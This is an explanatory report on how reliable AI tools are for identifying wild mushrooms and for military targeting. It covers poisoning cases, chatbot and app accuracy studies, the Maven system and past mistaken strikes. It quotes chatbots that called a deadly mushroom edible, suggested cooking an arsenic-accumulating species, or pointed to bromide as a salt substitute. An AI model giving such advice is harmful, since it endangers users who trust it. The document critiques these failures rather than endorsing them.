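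The most serious of the three cases involved a nine-year-old boy. Changjiang Daily (2026) reported in *After AI Identified Them as “Non-toxic”* that he and his parents had picked what looked like termite mushrooms, a prized edible kind, and checked them with an AI tool before cooking them. All three fell ill. The mushrooms contained amatoxins, the poisons in death caps and destroying angels, and the boy's liver failed. He recovered after eight days in intensive care.

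Deng Youping, head of paediatrics at the Wuhan hospital that appears to have treated him, explained the course of such a poisoning in People's Daily Health's *Family of Three Poisoned After AI Identifies Mushrooms* (2026). The patient has no symptoms for six to twelve hours, then starts vomiting and has diarrhoea. The patient then seems to recover for a day or two while the poison damages the liver. By the time the patient gets worse again, the damage is often severe. There is no specific antidote, and cooking does not destroy the toxin.

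The medical evidence is strong, but the two newspapers differ on what the tool did. Changjiang Daily reported that it called the mushrooms "non-toxic", while People's Daily Health reported that it merely gave no warning that they were poisonous. People's Daily Health added that the parents had years of experience and used the AI tool to be on the safe side. The tool may therefore have removed their last doubt, but it was probably not the reason they picked the mushrooms.

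This one family could easily be entered in a database several times because news reports disagree about its details. Litchi News (2026) described a Wuhan family with a sick four-year-old girl. People's Daily Health mentioned the girl in its headline but the boy in its text. In November, CCTV News (2026), in *Extremely Unreliable!*, described a poisoned family of three in Guizhou, a province hundreds of kilometres from Wuhan. A clip from Xiaoyang Video (2026) said that family included a nine-year-old boy who had spent eight days in intensive care. Guizhou's state broadcaster had republished the Changjiang Daily article, which names no city, and this is probably how the family came to be reported as being in Guizhou. The girl may be a real second patient or another garbled detail.

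### Books and bots

In 2023 foragers noticed a flood of mushroom guides on Amazon that seemed to be written by AI. Public Citizen found that one publisher, Qarrar Press, had released as many as 30 in a day. Journalists ran samples of suspicious books and their descriptions through detection software, which rated some as 100% likely to be AI-generated, but such software can also mistake human writing for AI writing. Rick Claypool, the forager who wrote the Public Citizen report, bought the publisher's Rhode Island guide and searched for its phrases online. Most of the text matched a website connected to a supplement business, and several pages came from a mycologist's presentation. A person could have copied that much without AI, and Claypool concluded that the books' origin was unclear. Amazon responded to the wider flood of books by limiting authors and publishers to three new titles a day.

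The best-known injury attributed to an AI-written mushroom guide rests on an anonymous post. In August 2024 a Reddit user wrote that their whole family, in Britain, had been in hospital after relying on a guide from a large online retailer, which they did not name. The user believed that AI had produced the book's pictures and some of its text. No hospital, retailer or named relative appears to have confirmed the story. It could be true, but it is weaker evidence than a court complaint, where someone usually has to give a name and defend the claim.

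FungiFriend, by contrast, was definitely a chatbot, but nobody is known to have eaten anything on its advice. Meta automatically added it to the 13,500-member Facebook group that Gilbert moderates. According to 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Added to Mushroom Foraging Facebook Group Immediately Gives Tips*, a member asked it how to cook *Sarcosphaera coronaria*. This mushroom accumulates arsenic and has caused at least one death. FungiFriend called it "edible but rare" and mentioned sautéing it in butter, adding it to soup and pickling it. A moderator said the group would remove the bot.

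Other people have caught similar errors before anyone was hurt. Gizmodo, a technology site, got Google's AI search to produce a recipe for *Amanita ocreata*, a deadly mushroom. Claypool gave GPT Mycology, a customised version of ChatGPT, a photograph of a deadly galerina, which contains the same kind of poison as a death cap. The chatbot described the gills incorrectly and missed the ring on the stem, errors that could lead a beginner to mistake the mushroom for an edible species.

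Gizmodo's reporter and Claypool were looking for errors, and the member who questioned FungiFriend probably was too. Beginners are more likely to need the answer but less likely to catch a mistake in it. Claypool told 404 Media that a beginner who gets bad advice in a public group has a good chance of seeing someone correct it. A conversation with a bot is private, and beginners may prefer it because they are afraid of asking a stupid question.

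### Bromide instead of salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an American emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He grew more paranoid and began to hallucinate. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

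The man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he used sodium bromide he had bought online. He told the doctors he had learned from ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. They suspected that the answer was about another use, such as cleaning. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide. ChatGPT said that the context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible but doesn't establish what he read, since he may have used another version and worded his question differently.

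Even so, the argument that AI caused the harm is in one respect stronger here than in the mushroom cases. People have always mistaken poisonous mushrooms for edible ones, so Hickman or the Wuhan family might have made the same error without AI. Hardly anyone seasons food with sodium bromide, and bromide poisoning, common when doctors prescribed bromide as a sedative, has been rare since American regulators phased it out of medicines in the 1970s and 1980s. The man planned to give up chloride himself, but he probably got the idea of using bromide from something he read, and he named ChatGPT as the source.

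### How these cases compare with ordinary poisonings

Public Citizen cites 133,700 mushroom poisonings in the United States between 1999 and 2019, or 7,428 a year, of which about 700 caused significant harm and 52 were fatal. The years must be wrong:

133,700 / 7,428 ≈ 18 years

The figures given for 1999 to 2019 match those in Brandenburg and Ward's *Mushroom poisoning epidemiology in the United States* (2018), which covers only 1999 to 2016. Over those 18 years, the 52 deaths come to about three a year.

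The 7,428 cases are also a poor comparison for people who use apps. Brandenburg and Ward found that 62% involved children under six and that most caused little or no harm. The roughly 39 serious injuries a year are more like what happened to Hickman.

More recent totals show no obvious jump. Christensen reports about 6,500 calls to American poison centres about mushrooms in 2022 and more than 7,250 in the first ten months of 2023. Calls rose, but both totals are below the older yearly average, and foraging had become more popular in the meantime. In California alone, 47 people fell ill between November 2025 and May 2026, according to KGW's *California warns of largest deadly wild mushroom poisoning outbreak in U.S. history* (2026). That is about four times as many as in all the photograph cases above.

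People also make the same mistakes without AI. In June 2026, the month of the Doubao case, a 60-year-old woman in Wuhan made soup from mushrooms she had picked in a park and was hospitalised. Yangcheng Evening News (2026) reported that local enthusiasts identified the mushrooms as green-spored parasols from a photograph of the leftover soup.

None of these totals shows how many people had consulted an app. Jonathan Colvin, who runs a poison centre in Ohio, told Christensen that it isn't always clear whether a call is connected to foraging. The number of cases involving AI could be much larger than press reports suggest. China's disease control agency investigated 599 mushroom poisoning incidents in 2024, according to Li, Zhang and colleagues in *Mushroom Poisoning Outbreaks*. If people had asked an AI tool first in just one in twenty of those incidents, that would be about 30 in a year, far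 more than the handful in the news, though some of those people would have eaten the mushrooms anyway. Poison centres could find out more by asking every caller whether they had used an app and what it had displayed.

### Official warnings

In September 2026 two South Korean agencies, the Rural Development Administration and the Korea Forest Service, warned people not to use chatbots or photo apps to decide whether a wild mushroom is edible. According to the OECD's *South Korean Authorities Warn Against Using AI for Wild Mushroom Identification*, only 17% of the country's native mushrooms are confirmed as edible. The summary mentions no poisoning caused by AI, so the warning shouldn't count as another case. Food safety officials in China's Sichuan province gave similar advice in July, adding that even local people can misjudge a mushroom.

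Deng and CCTV News advise people who have eaten a suspicious mushroom to bring any leftovers to the hospital so that doctors can identify the poison, but neither suggests saving the AI tool's answer. In the United States, the Poison Help line is 1-800-222-1222.

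## Can a photograph show that a mushroom is safe?

A photograph can show which species a mushroom looks like, but not whether the mushroom contains poison. Experts told CCTV News that identification apps have the same limit. An app's image classifier picks the highest-scoring species on its list, and the app then looks up separately whether people eat that species. The word "edible" on the screen therefore describes a species, and it applies to the mushroom in the photograph only if every earlier step was correct.

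### From a photograph to a name

Many apps use a neural network, a program with a very large number of internal settings. Developers adjust these settings until the program sorts labelled photographs correctly, without giving it rules such as "white gills and a ring mean danger". According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Edible Mushroom Cultivation, Breeding, and Classification*, the networks start with raw pixels and build up to features such as cap shape, gill spacing and surface texture. These networks can work well on a narrow task. The best model in *A Comparative Analysis of CNN Architectures, Fusion Strategies, and Explainable AI* distinguished seven similar species of inky cap with 89% accuracy, relying on caps and stems much as an expert would.

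But the photograph has to show the features. A photograph of the top of a cap is almost never enough, as Public Citizen points out. An experienced forager also checks the underside, the stem and its base, whether the mushroom grows on soil or wood, which trees are nearby, how it smells and whether the flesh changes colour when cut. Many foragers also take a spore print, the coloured dust that a cap drops on paper overnight. Even these checks may not identify the mushroom, since some fungi have to be examined under a microscope, according to *Transfer Learning and Mixup for Fine-Grained Few-Shot Fungi Classification* (2025).

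The missing features are often the ones that separate a poisonous mushroom from its edible lookalike. The death cap has white gills and the edible field mushroom has pinkish to brownish ones, as the German news site tünews (2026) explains, but a photograph from above doesn't show the gills. The death cap also grows from a sac at the base of its stem, which stays in the ground if the forager cuts the mushroom instead of digging it up. A specialist interviewed by CCTV News compared a deadly white amanita with the white termite mushroom, a relative of the kind that the nine-year-old Chinese boy's family thought they had found. The amanita has a ring on its stem and a sac at the base, while the termite mushroom has no ring and has a long root that runs down to a termite nest. Most of these differences would not be visible in a photograph of the two white caps in a basket.

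The network next gives each species a raw score, *z*, and a standard formula turns the raw scores into the final ones, which are shares of a total:

share of species A = e^(z of A) / sum of e^z over all species on the list

Suppose an app lists only three species. For one photograph, its raw scores are 5 for the field mushroom, 3 for the wood mushroom (also edible) and 2 for the death cap, which give shares of about 84%, 11% and 4%. If somebody then photographs a mushroom that resembles none of the three, the raw scores might drop to −5, −7 and −8. The shares would still be 84%, 11% and 4%, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. It would therefore be badly wrong to read the second photograph's 84% as an 84% chance that the mushroom is a field mushroom.

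Developers can make an app decline to answer when even the best match is poor, but they have to choose the threshold. They have a commercial reason to let the app answer on weak matches, since users may mistake a vague answer for a malfunction, as Public Citizen notes.

Many mushroom species are missing from the apps' lists. In October 2021 one popular app recognised 210 species, another 530 and a third, Mushroom Identificator, 900, according to *Automatic Fungi Recognition*. North America alone has more than 5,000 species of fleshy mushroom. The lists have grown since then, but the Atlas of Danish Fungi, which supplied the photographs for the research collection *FungiTastic* (2024), still receives reports of species new to it. Rare or poorly recorded species make up about 20% of confirmed observations, according to *Improving Fungi Prototype Representations for Few-Shot Classification*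 (2025), and are often missing from the training data.

When an app has no label for a species, it may still identify the genus, the group of closely related species. In *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*, researchers gave the app Flora Incognita photographs of seven plant species that were absent from its training data. It got the genus right for 61.5% of the pictures. This is a respectable result for a meadow survey, but a forager who relied on the genus alone could die, because *Amanita* contains both the edible Caesar's amanita and the death cap.

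### From a name to a meal

In the last stage, the app looks up the name, and the answer can be wrong even if the name is right. Some puffballs are edible only when young, and a rotten specimen of an edible species gets the same entry as a fresh one. Authorities also disagree about some species. Quesma, a software company, found the yellow knight on both Poland's official list of mushrooms that people may sell and Wikipedia's list of deadly ones.

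Ruling out the notorious groups doesn't show that a mushroom is safe either. *Application of Graphitized Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes Combined with Orbitrap High-Resolution Mass Spectrometry* describes 45 samples of wild mushrooms collected around Zunyi, in Guizhou province, where poisonings are common. Some samples contained the death cap's main poisons even though they didn't look like an amanita.

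### How often the tools are right

The main test from before 2025 is an Australian study, *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023). Researchers photographed 78 specimens that people had sent to the poison centre and the botanic gardens of the state of Victoria. A mycologist had confirmed each species. Three researchers then independently ran the pictures through three apps.

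Picture Mushroom did best, correctly naming 49% of all specimens and 44% of the poisonous ones. Mushroom Identificator and iNaturalist each named 35% of all specimens, and 30% and 40% of the poisonous ones respectively. Mushroom Identificator did best on the death cap, recognising it 67% of the time, compared with 60% for Picture Mushroom and 27% for iNaturalist. These rankings mean little, because the margin of error for Picture Mushroom's 49% ran from 0 to 100%. The broader finding that no app was reliable is much better supported, although photographs sent to a poison centre may be harder to identify than average. Public Citizen reports that the apps also gave poisonous Australian species the names of similar edible ones from North America.

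Some newer apps seem to be better. South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* describes a study in the journal *npj Science of Food* that tested 12 tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven, and the worst more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. Accuracy fell sharply when undergrowth hid part of the mushroom, when the light was poor, and when the mushroom was still a button or had already been cleaned for cooking. Checking a mushroom in the kitchen is therefore likely to give a worse answer than checking it in the woods.

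General-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, are neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the specialised apps. In 2026, Quesma tested a range of general-purpose models on 1,040 photographs of 55 species from *FungiTastic*, asking each model for the five most likely species. In a later round that included newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked the right species first for 65% of the photographs and included it in its five for 85%. The figures were 54% and 73% for GPT-6 Astra, and 51% and 70% for Claude Fable 5.1.

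An overall score also doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. The table gives some of Quesma's results for individual species, combined across the first-round models.

| Mushroom in the photograph | Named correctly | Named as an edible species instead | A typical edible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap (deadly) | 46% | 17% | Grisette |
| Funeral bell (deadly) | 39% | 23% | Sheathed woodtuft |
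| Fool's funnel (deadly) | 30% | 49% | The miller |
| Splendid webcap (deadly) | 16% | 27% | Chanterelle |
| Fatal dapperling (deadly) | 5% | 32% | White dapperling |
| Hornbeam bolete (edible) | 9% | 73% | Brown birch bolete |

The hornbeam bolete had one of the lowest accuracy scores, but the models usually mistook it for the brown birch bolete, which is also edible, so that mistake would not harm a forager. The models correctly identified the poisonous fool's funnel more than three times as often, but they still named an edible species for about half of its photographs.

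Even the two Gemini models that led the first round called about 12% of the poisonous mushrooms edible. Qwen3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, did so for over a third. Muse Spark 1.2 looked safe mainly because it often declined to guess, though that is a good policy when identifying mushrooms.

Quesma's test has limits. It used single photographs, mostly of species found in northern Europe, and did not allow the models to express any doubt. The photographs come from a public collection, so some models may have been trained on them. If so, those models would probably do worse on a forager's own photographs. Gemini's 65% can't be taken as an improvement on the Australian 49%, because the two tests used different mushrooms.

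These scores are good by human standards. *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, a German study, found that laypeople recognised an average of two out of twelve local fungi and judged the edibility of 36% correctly. But someone who can't name a mushroom has a good reason not to eat it. A tool that names it correctly two times in three may remove that reason, and the person usually won't be able to tell when the tool is wrong.

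### When one mistake costs more than the other

An app can call an edible mushroom poisonous, and the forager loses a meal, or it can call a poisonous one edible. Ordinary accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so *FungiTastic* proposes a second measure that penalizes calling a poisonous species edible much more heavily than the reverse.

FungiCLEF, a yearly competition in recognising fungi, has used a separate penalty for confusing poisonous and edible species, and this penalty can change which system wins. *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning* (2024) reports one system that identified 79.0% of the public test set correctly and another that identified 70.8%. The less accurate system did better on the penalty, scoring 0.070 against the other's 0.165, where lower is better.

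The 2025 competition scored systems by top-5 accuracy, according to *Transfer Learning and Mixup for Fine-Grained Few-Shot Fungi Classification*. A system succeeds if the right species is anywhere among its first five answers, so it would get full marks for a photograph of a death cap even if it listed four edible mushrooms first. This measure is sensible for a naturalist who will go through the list, but poor for an app that displays only the first name.

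Unequal costs also change when a person should eat. Suppose that eating a poisonous mushroom is 100 times as bad as throwing away a good one, and let *p* be the chance that the mushroom is poisonous. Eating it has an expected cost of 100 × *p*. Throwing it away costs 1, but only if it was good, so the expected cost is 1 − *p*. Eating is the better choice only if:

100p < 1 − p, which means p < 1/101

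The limit is just under 1%. In the invented app with three species, the death cap's share was 4%. Even if that share were a true probability, the forager should throw the mushroom away, although the app would display "field mushroom, edible". The forager needs to know the combined chance of every poisonous species, which an app that displays only the top name doesn't show.

Another invented example shows how the risk builds up. People photograph 1,000 mushrooms, of which 20 are deadly and 980 are edible. A tool calls 10% of the deadly ones edible, a slightly lower error rate than the leading models had in Quesma's first round. It correctly calls 80% of the edible ones edible.

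| | Tool says "edible" | Tool says anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Edible | 784 | 196 | 980 |
| Total | 786 | 214 | 1,000 |

Two of the 786 mushrooms with an "edible" label are deadly, or one in 393. This is a real improvement on one in 50, the risk of eating a mushroom from the pile at random. For a person who eats 100 such meals, each a single mushroom from a separate find, the chance of at least one deadly meal is:

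1 − (392/393)^100 ≈ 22%

About 78% of people who relied on the tool for a hundred meals would come to no harm, so a forager could do so without learning that it was unsafe. Gilbert, the Facebook moderator whose friend trusted Google Lens, says people tell him they do this all the time and have never been ill.

Each of these meals passes the test above, because its risk of one in 393 is well below the limit of one in 101. But that limit counts a poisoning as 100 lost mushrooms, which may be fair for a night of illness but is absurd for a death. If a death is as bad as a million lost meals, the limit drops to about one in a million. To meet it with the same pile of mushrooms, the tool could label only about one in 25,000 deadly specimens edible. Quesma's best models made that mistake on about one in eight photographs of poisonous mushrooms.

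The result also depends on where people pick. If 200 of the 1,000 mushrooms were deadly, the same tool would approve 20 of them along with 640 good ones, so one in 33 mushrooms labeled "edible" would be deadly. An app that works well in a Danish beech wood can be much more dangerous where deadly mushrooms are more common.

### What the tools are good for

Using an app to learn is still reasonable. Public Citizen, a critic of the industry, calls the apps powerful educational tools for someone who wants to know about a spider on the ceiling or a flower by the path. A wrong name does little harm in those cases, and the user can look up the species and compare it with the find. Vorderbruggen, an American foraging writer, argues that mushrooms are in one way easier for AI than plants, because many toadstools last only three to five days and the specimens that people notice therefore look much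 alike. This is plausible for some species, but fungi also vary with age, season and local conditions.

Poison centres have a stronger case for using the tools. Their staff often have to work from a photograph while a patient waits, and they know how far to trust an answer. A toxicologist can treat an app's suggestions as a list of species to rule out. If a deadly species comes third, the toxicologist has reason to test the patient's liver, so a model that includes the right species in its top five for 85% of photographs could help. But the toxicologist can't rely on the same list to send the patient home. The Australian researchers concluded that apps might in future assist both toxicologists and the public, but were not yet reliable enough to exclude a poisonous mushroom on their own.

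The medical review *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* warns that false reassurance from an app may make people put off seeing a doctor after eating a poisonous mushroom. The temporary recovery that Deng described could make an app's "edible" label even more convincing.

Tools that frighten people too easily also cause problems. Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* ("Is eating something mouldy serious?", 2026) reports that thousands of people, anxious after a quick AI search, have overloaded the phone lines of French poison centres since the summer. A worried person should still call, but if a tool sent everyone to the poison centre, people who had eaten a death cap would find the line busy.

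### Do warnings solve the problem?

App makers often promise an answer about safety and then warn people not to rely on it. The App Store listing for *Mushroom Identification* says the app can tell users "in just a few seconds" whether a mushroom is edible or dangerous, then warns that it can give false results and that many people have died. *Mushroom Identifier & Forage*, also on the App Store, promises to "instantly identify if it's safe to eat with AI". The listing for *Mushroom Identifier* claims 95.07% accuracy, but it also asks users to upload "a photo of an insect", so the figure may come from a different product.

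Chatbots are more careful. In its second test, Quesma asked models what the mushroom was and no longer limited them to giving a name. Nine models each received 360 photographs of poisonous species, for 3,240 replies in total. Only one reply, from Gemini 3.8 Flash, named an edible species without any warning. It identified a brown roll-rim, which can kill, as a shiitake. A few others gave weaker warnings. People who obeyed the warnings would almost never have eaten a poisonous mushroom because of these replies.

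But a warning that accompanies nearly every answer doesn't help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Requests for more evidence, such as a picture of the gills or a spore print, are somewhat more useful. Gemini 3.8 Flash included such a request in 32% of its correct replies and 81% of its wrong ones, so a request suggests the answer is wrong, though almost a fifth of its wrong replies came without one. GPT-6 Astra included one in all of its wrong replies, but also in 88% of its correct ones. Astra is the safer of the two for a cautious user, but an impatient user may stop responding to its requests.

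Agreement between chatbots is weak evidence that a mushroom is safe, because the same cracked brown cap can mislead them all. Quesma published eight models' replies to the photograph that Gemini took for a shiitake. All eight suggested an edible species, and five said it was shiitake. Quesma picked its examples by hand, so they don't show how often this happens.

A reply can also include risky advice alongside a sound warning. Quesma showed nine models a photograph of a death cap taken from above. Only two mentioned the death cap, and most identified it as a brittlegill, a group with many edible members. The models told the user not to eat it, but several also described how foragers test a brittlegill by tasting a small piece and spitting it out, which is poor advice for a beginner who has found a death cap.

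In Quesma's first test, the same kinds of model gave no disclaimers when told to return only a list of names. A developer who builds a mushroom app on one of these models might give it a similar instruction to keep the screen tidy. Public Citizen wants reminders with every answer instead of a single notice in the terms of use, error rates that users can see in advance, and no edibility rating for a mushroom that AI has identified. The last proposal seems the most useful, because it removes a false "edible" rating instead of adding a warning to it. One app in the App Store goes part of the way. It rates mushrooms as deadly, poisonous, not edible, edible with caution or unknown, and highlights deadly lookalikes in red.

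Anses, the French food safety agency, advises against eating any mushroom that only a recognition app has identified, as do the South Korean authorities. *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre* (Landais, 2026) reports that the agency counted 700 mushroom poisonings between the start of September and 21 October 2026. *Cueillette de champignons* (Leduc, 2026) reports 211 in Nouvelle-Aquitaine in October under a headline that attributes the surge to AI, but this figure, like the American totals, doesn't show how many people had used an app.

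Old household tests cannot show that a mushroom is safe. Neither garlic nor a silver spoon changes colour in response to the poison, and *Toxic tales from daily life at the Tox* (2026) states that no simple chemical reaction separates poisonous mushrooms from safe ones. Tox Info Suisse, the Swiss poison centre that published it, says the only safe method is to have an expert examine the mushrooms at an official inspection point. It is asking the public to sign a petition to keep these inspection points open.

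## How is AI used to choose military targets, and which earlier mistakes are linked to it?

Like a mushroom app, software that picks out vehicles in drone video can only identify what something looks like. Whether an army may attack a vehicle depends on facts the video doesn't show, such as who is inside and what they are doing. Armed forces therefore combine images with other data and generally leave the final decision to people.

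### From a picture to a strike

Soldiers call the steps leading to an attack the kill chain. *What is the kill chain*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists six stages: find an enemy object, fix its position and status, track it, choose a weapon, attack, and assess the result. Software can help at every stage. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm in war, follows a fictional strike through the kinds of program that advanced militaries now use. A simpler invented example is a white van that stops at a disused warehouse every evening.

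Armies use object detection to find possible targets, such as a van, in satellite images or drone video. A neural network draws a box around each object it recognises and attaches a label and a score, such as "van, 0.81". The software hides boxes that score below a threshold set by operators. Lowering the threshold reveals more real vans, but also more sheds that look like vans. Another program may compare new images with old ones and flag changes, such as traffic at a building that nobody used last month. Neither program can tell whether a van is delivering weapons or bread.

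Other software merges the pictures with everything else the army has collected. It may link the van to a phone that enters the area at the same time each evening, look up the phone's registered owner, and translate the owner's messages. Each link can be wrong, because people lend each other phones and language models mistranslate dialects. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which worked with Airwars on its kill chain project, described one such error in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. Israeli software had reportedly taken an Arabic word for "payment" to mean "payload" and put people on a target list before somebody caught the mistake.

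Some armies also score people on how likely they are to be fighters. Developers start with a group whose status the army thinks it knows, and the program finds features, such as whom people call and where they go, that separate fighters from everyone else. It then scores the rest of the population on those features. A fighter's brother, doctor or landlord may share several of them. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, 200 of them fighters, and the program flags 90% of the fighters and 2% of the others. It flags 180 fighters and 196 other people, so a flagged person is slightly more likely to be a civilian than a fighter.

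Errors also carry over from one program to the next. If the match between the van and the phone, the owner's name, and the owner's score are each right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time.

The software can then rank the candidates by importance, urgency and which weapons can reach them. The ranking affects which candidates people examine first and how much time they have left for the others, though it adds no new claim about the van.

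An analyst should now check the case against the van, preferably using sources the software didn't use. A military lawyer may advise whether the van is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander weighs that advice and approves or rejects the strike. But if all three rely on the same file, and it omits a family living above the warehouse, they can all work carefully and the commander can still approve the strike without knowing the family is there.

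### What Maven does, and how accurately

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after protests over its role in AI targeting, and Palantir stepped in (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). The name now covers both a collection of computer-vision algorithms from many contractors and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for using them.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers use the platform, which draws on data from military and commercial satellites and other sensors. Soldiers choose which algorithms to run, and the software highlights images for an analyst to review. If the analyst proposes a target, the platform sends the request up the chain of command, then to a unit that can fire, and finally back to analysts who examine the damage. It also displays a map of friendly forces. Without the platform, staff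 do most of this work by hand, which is slow and can cause its own errors.

The gain in speed is large. In exercises, about 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. Army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting decisions not to strike. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each decision would get:

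20 × 60 minutes / 1,000 = 1.2 minutes

Probasco presents this pace as a goal. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs Maven's algorithms, claimed that the system could already achieve it.

The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March 2026. The platform supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Because Maven was used so widely, its use in the campaign that hit the school in Minab is, by itself, little evidence of what caused the mistake.

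Published figures for Maven's accuracy vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cited an early report that, a week into combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building about 80% of the time. The journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* says the first models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Different locations and counting methods could account for much of the gap.

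The most useful comparison is from 2024, when published test results put Maven's accuracy at about 60% and that of human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps at 84%. Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in bad conditions. Airwars lists snow, dense foliage and decoys among the things that hinder it, and also gives a figure below 30% for deserts like western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. Soldiers told Probasco that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with its developers to improve it. In 2026 Khlaaf put the baseline accuracy of military AI at 30–60%, but she gave no source, and her range may restate the older figures. No newer test results for Maven appear to be public, and the 2024 figures don't show how well the current version works.

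Maven could be less accurate than an analyst and still be useful. If analysts miss 16% of objects, Maven misses 40%, and their misses are independent, together they miss 6.4% (0.16 × 0.40). The real gain would be smaller, because conditions such as snow can hide a tank from both. Getting that gain also means accepting everything either one flags, including the false alarms of both. The published percentages don't separate false alarms from missed objects. That distinction matters because a false alarm can kill civilians, while a missed tank mostly endangers soldiers.

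### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Software contributed to mistaken attacks long before Maven. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

The Patriot's software compared the speed, height and path of each object with rules that its programmers had written; it didn't learn from examples. A British board of inquiry found that the Tornado had met the rules for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. These rules covered missiles from around the world, and a narrower set based on Iraq's known weapons would have been safer. The battery also sent an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer, but it received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment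 had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later noted that real targets had been rare. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. The two mistaken shootdowns, which killed three people, amounted to about one in every 20,000 sorties. Even this very low error rate led to deaths because almost everything in the sky was friendly.

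The evidence that software contributed is stronger here than in any of the later cases, because an official inquiry examined what the system displayed and why. None of the armed forces involved in those cases has published anything comparable. The inquiry also found other contributing causes, including the crew's training and the missing electronic reply.

### The van near Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, at Barisha in north-western Syria. Two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving their friend Barakat Barakat home in a van. Shabibi writes that the three had been working at an olive press. American aircraft attacked the van and killed both cousins. Barakat survived but lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

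The military treated the men as combatants. NPR (2020), the American public radio network, found no evidence in the military's account that they were fighters or had meant to threaten the troops. NPR (2023) obtained confidential documents showing flaws in the Pentagon's claim that the airstrikes had not hit civilians. The military rejected Barakat's claim and has never released the results of a second review.

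Maven's role became public only when Manson's book came out. According to Shabibi's summary of the book, most American surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a van that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack. If this account is correct, the deaths quite possibly would not have happened without Maven, although someone might have noticed the van soon afterwards anyway.

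Yet Maven seems to have made no error, since it detected a vehicle that was really there. If Barakat is telling the truth, the mistake was the judgment that the people inside were hostile, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the software made that judgment. A better detector would also have found the van. The case shows how a correct detection can lead to deaths when it draws people's attention to something they have little time to identify.

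### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi and the strikes of February 2024

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on one of its bases in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq, and the blast killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student. His brother told Airwars that Abdul-Rahman had been standing a few metres away.

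That month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify targets for the strikes. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. She later called Maven "exceptionally critical to our function", according to Newswav's copy of an *Independent* article, *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

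The military has accepted that civilians died, but the numbers it has published differ. A report in late 2024 found it "more likely than not" that the strike had killed two civilians. According to Airwars, the Pentagon admitted only one civilian casualty in a review it released the next summer. In January 2025 the head of the US Air Force signed a letter of condolence to al-Rawi's brother that didn't mention how al-Rawi had died.

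When Airwars and *The Independent* asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson for the command said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point". The spokesperson added that the command had no way of knowing whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

Both replies can be true, but the second makes the first much weaker evidence. An investigation can find no sign of AI either because none was used or because nobody looked for it. Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, says they have not examined the technology used to choose targets. Moore's statement does not show that Maven found the parked car, because she was describing a night of strikes and her words would be true even if analysts had found the car without it.

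Even proof that Maven found the car wouldn't show that it contributed to al-Rawi's death in the way the Patriot's software contributed to the Tornado's loss. The military may have been right about the car but failed to see a man standing beside it, or seen him and fired anyway. To settle the question, an investigator would need the original images, the software's labels, and a record of who looked for civilians and when.

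Whitworth's agency later began attaching a standard notice to intelligence produced by AI. If the notices stay with the strike files, the military should be able to answer the question about more recent strikes, at least for the agency's own products.

### Somalia before and after Maven

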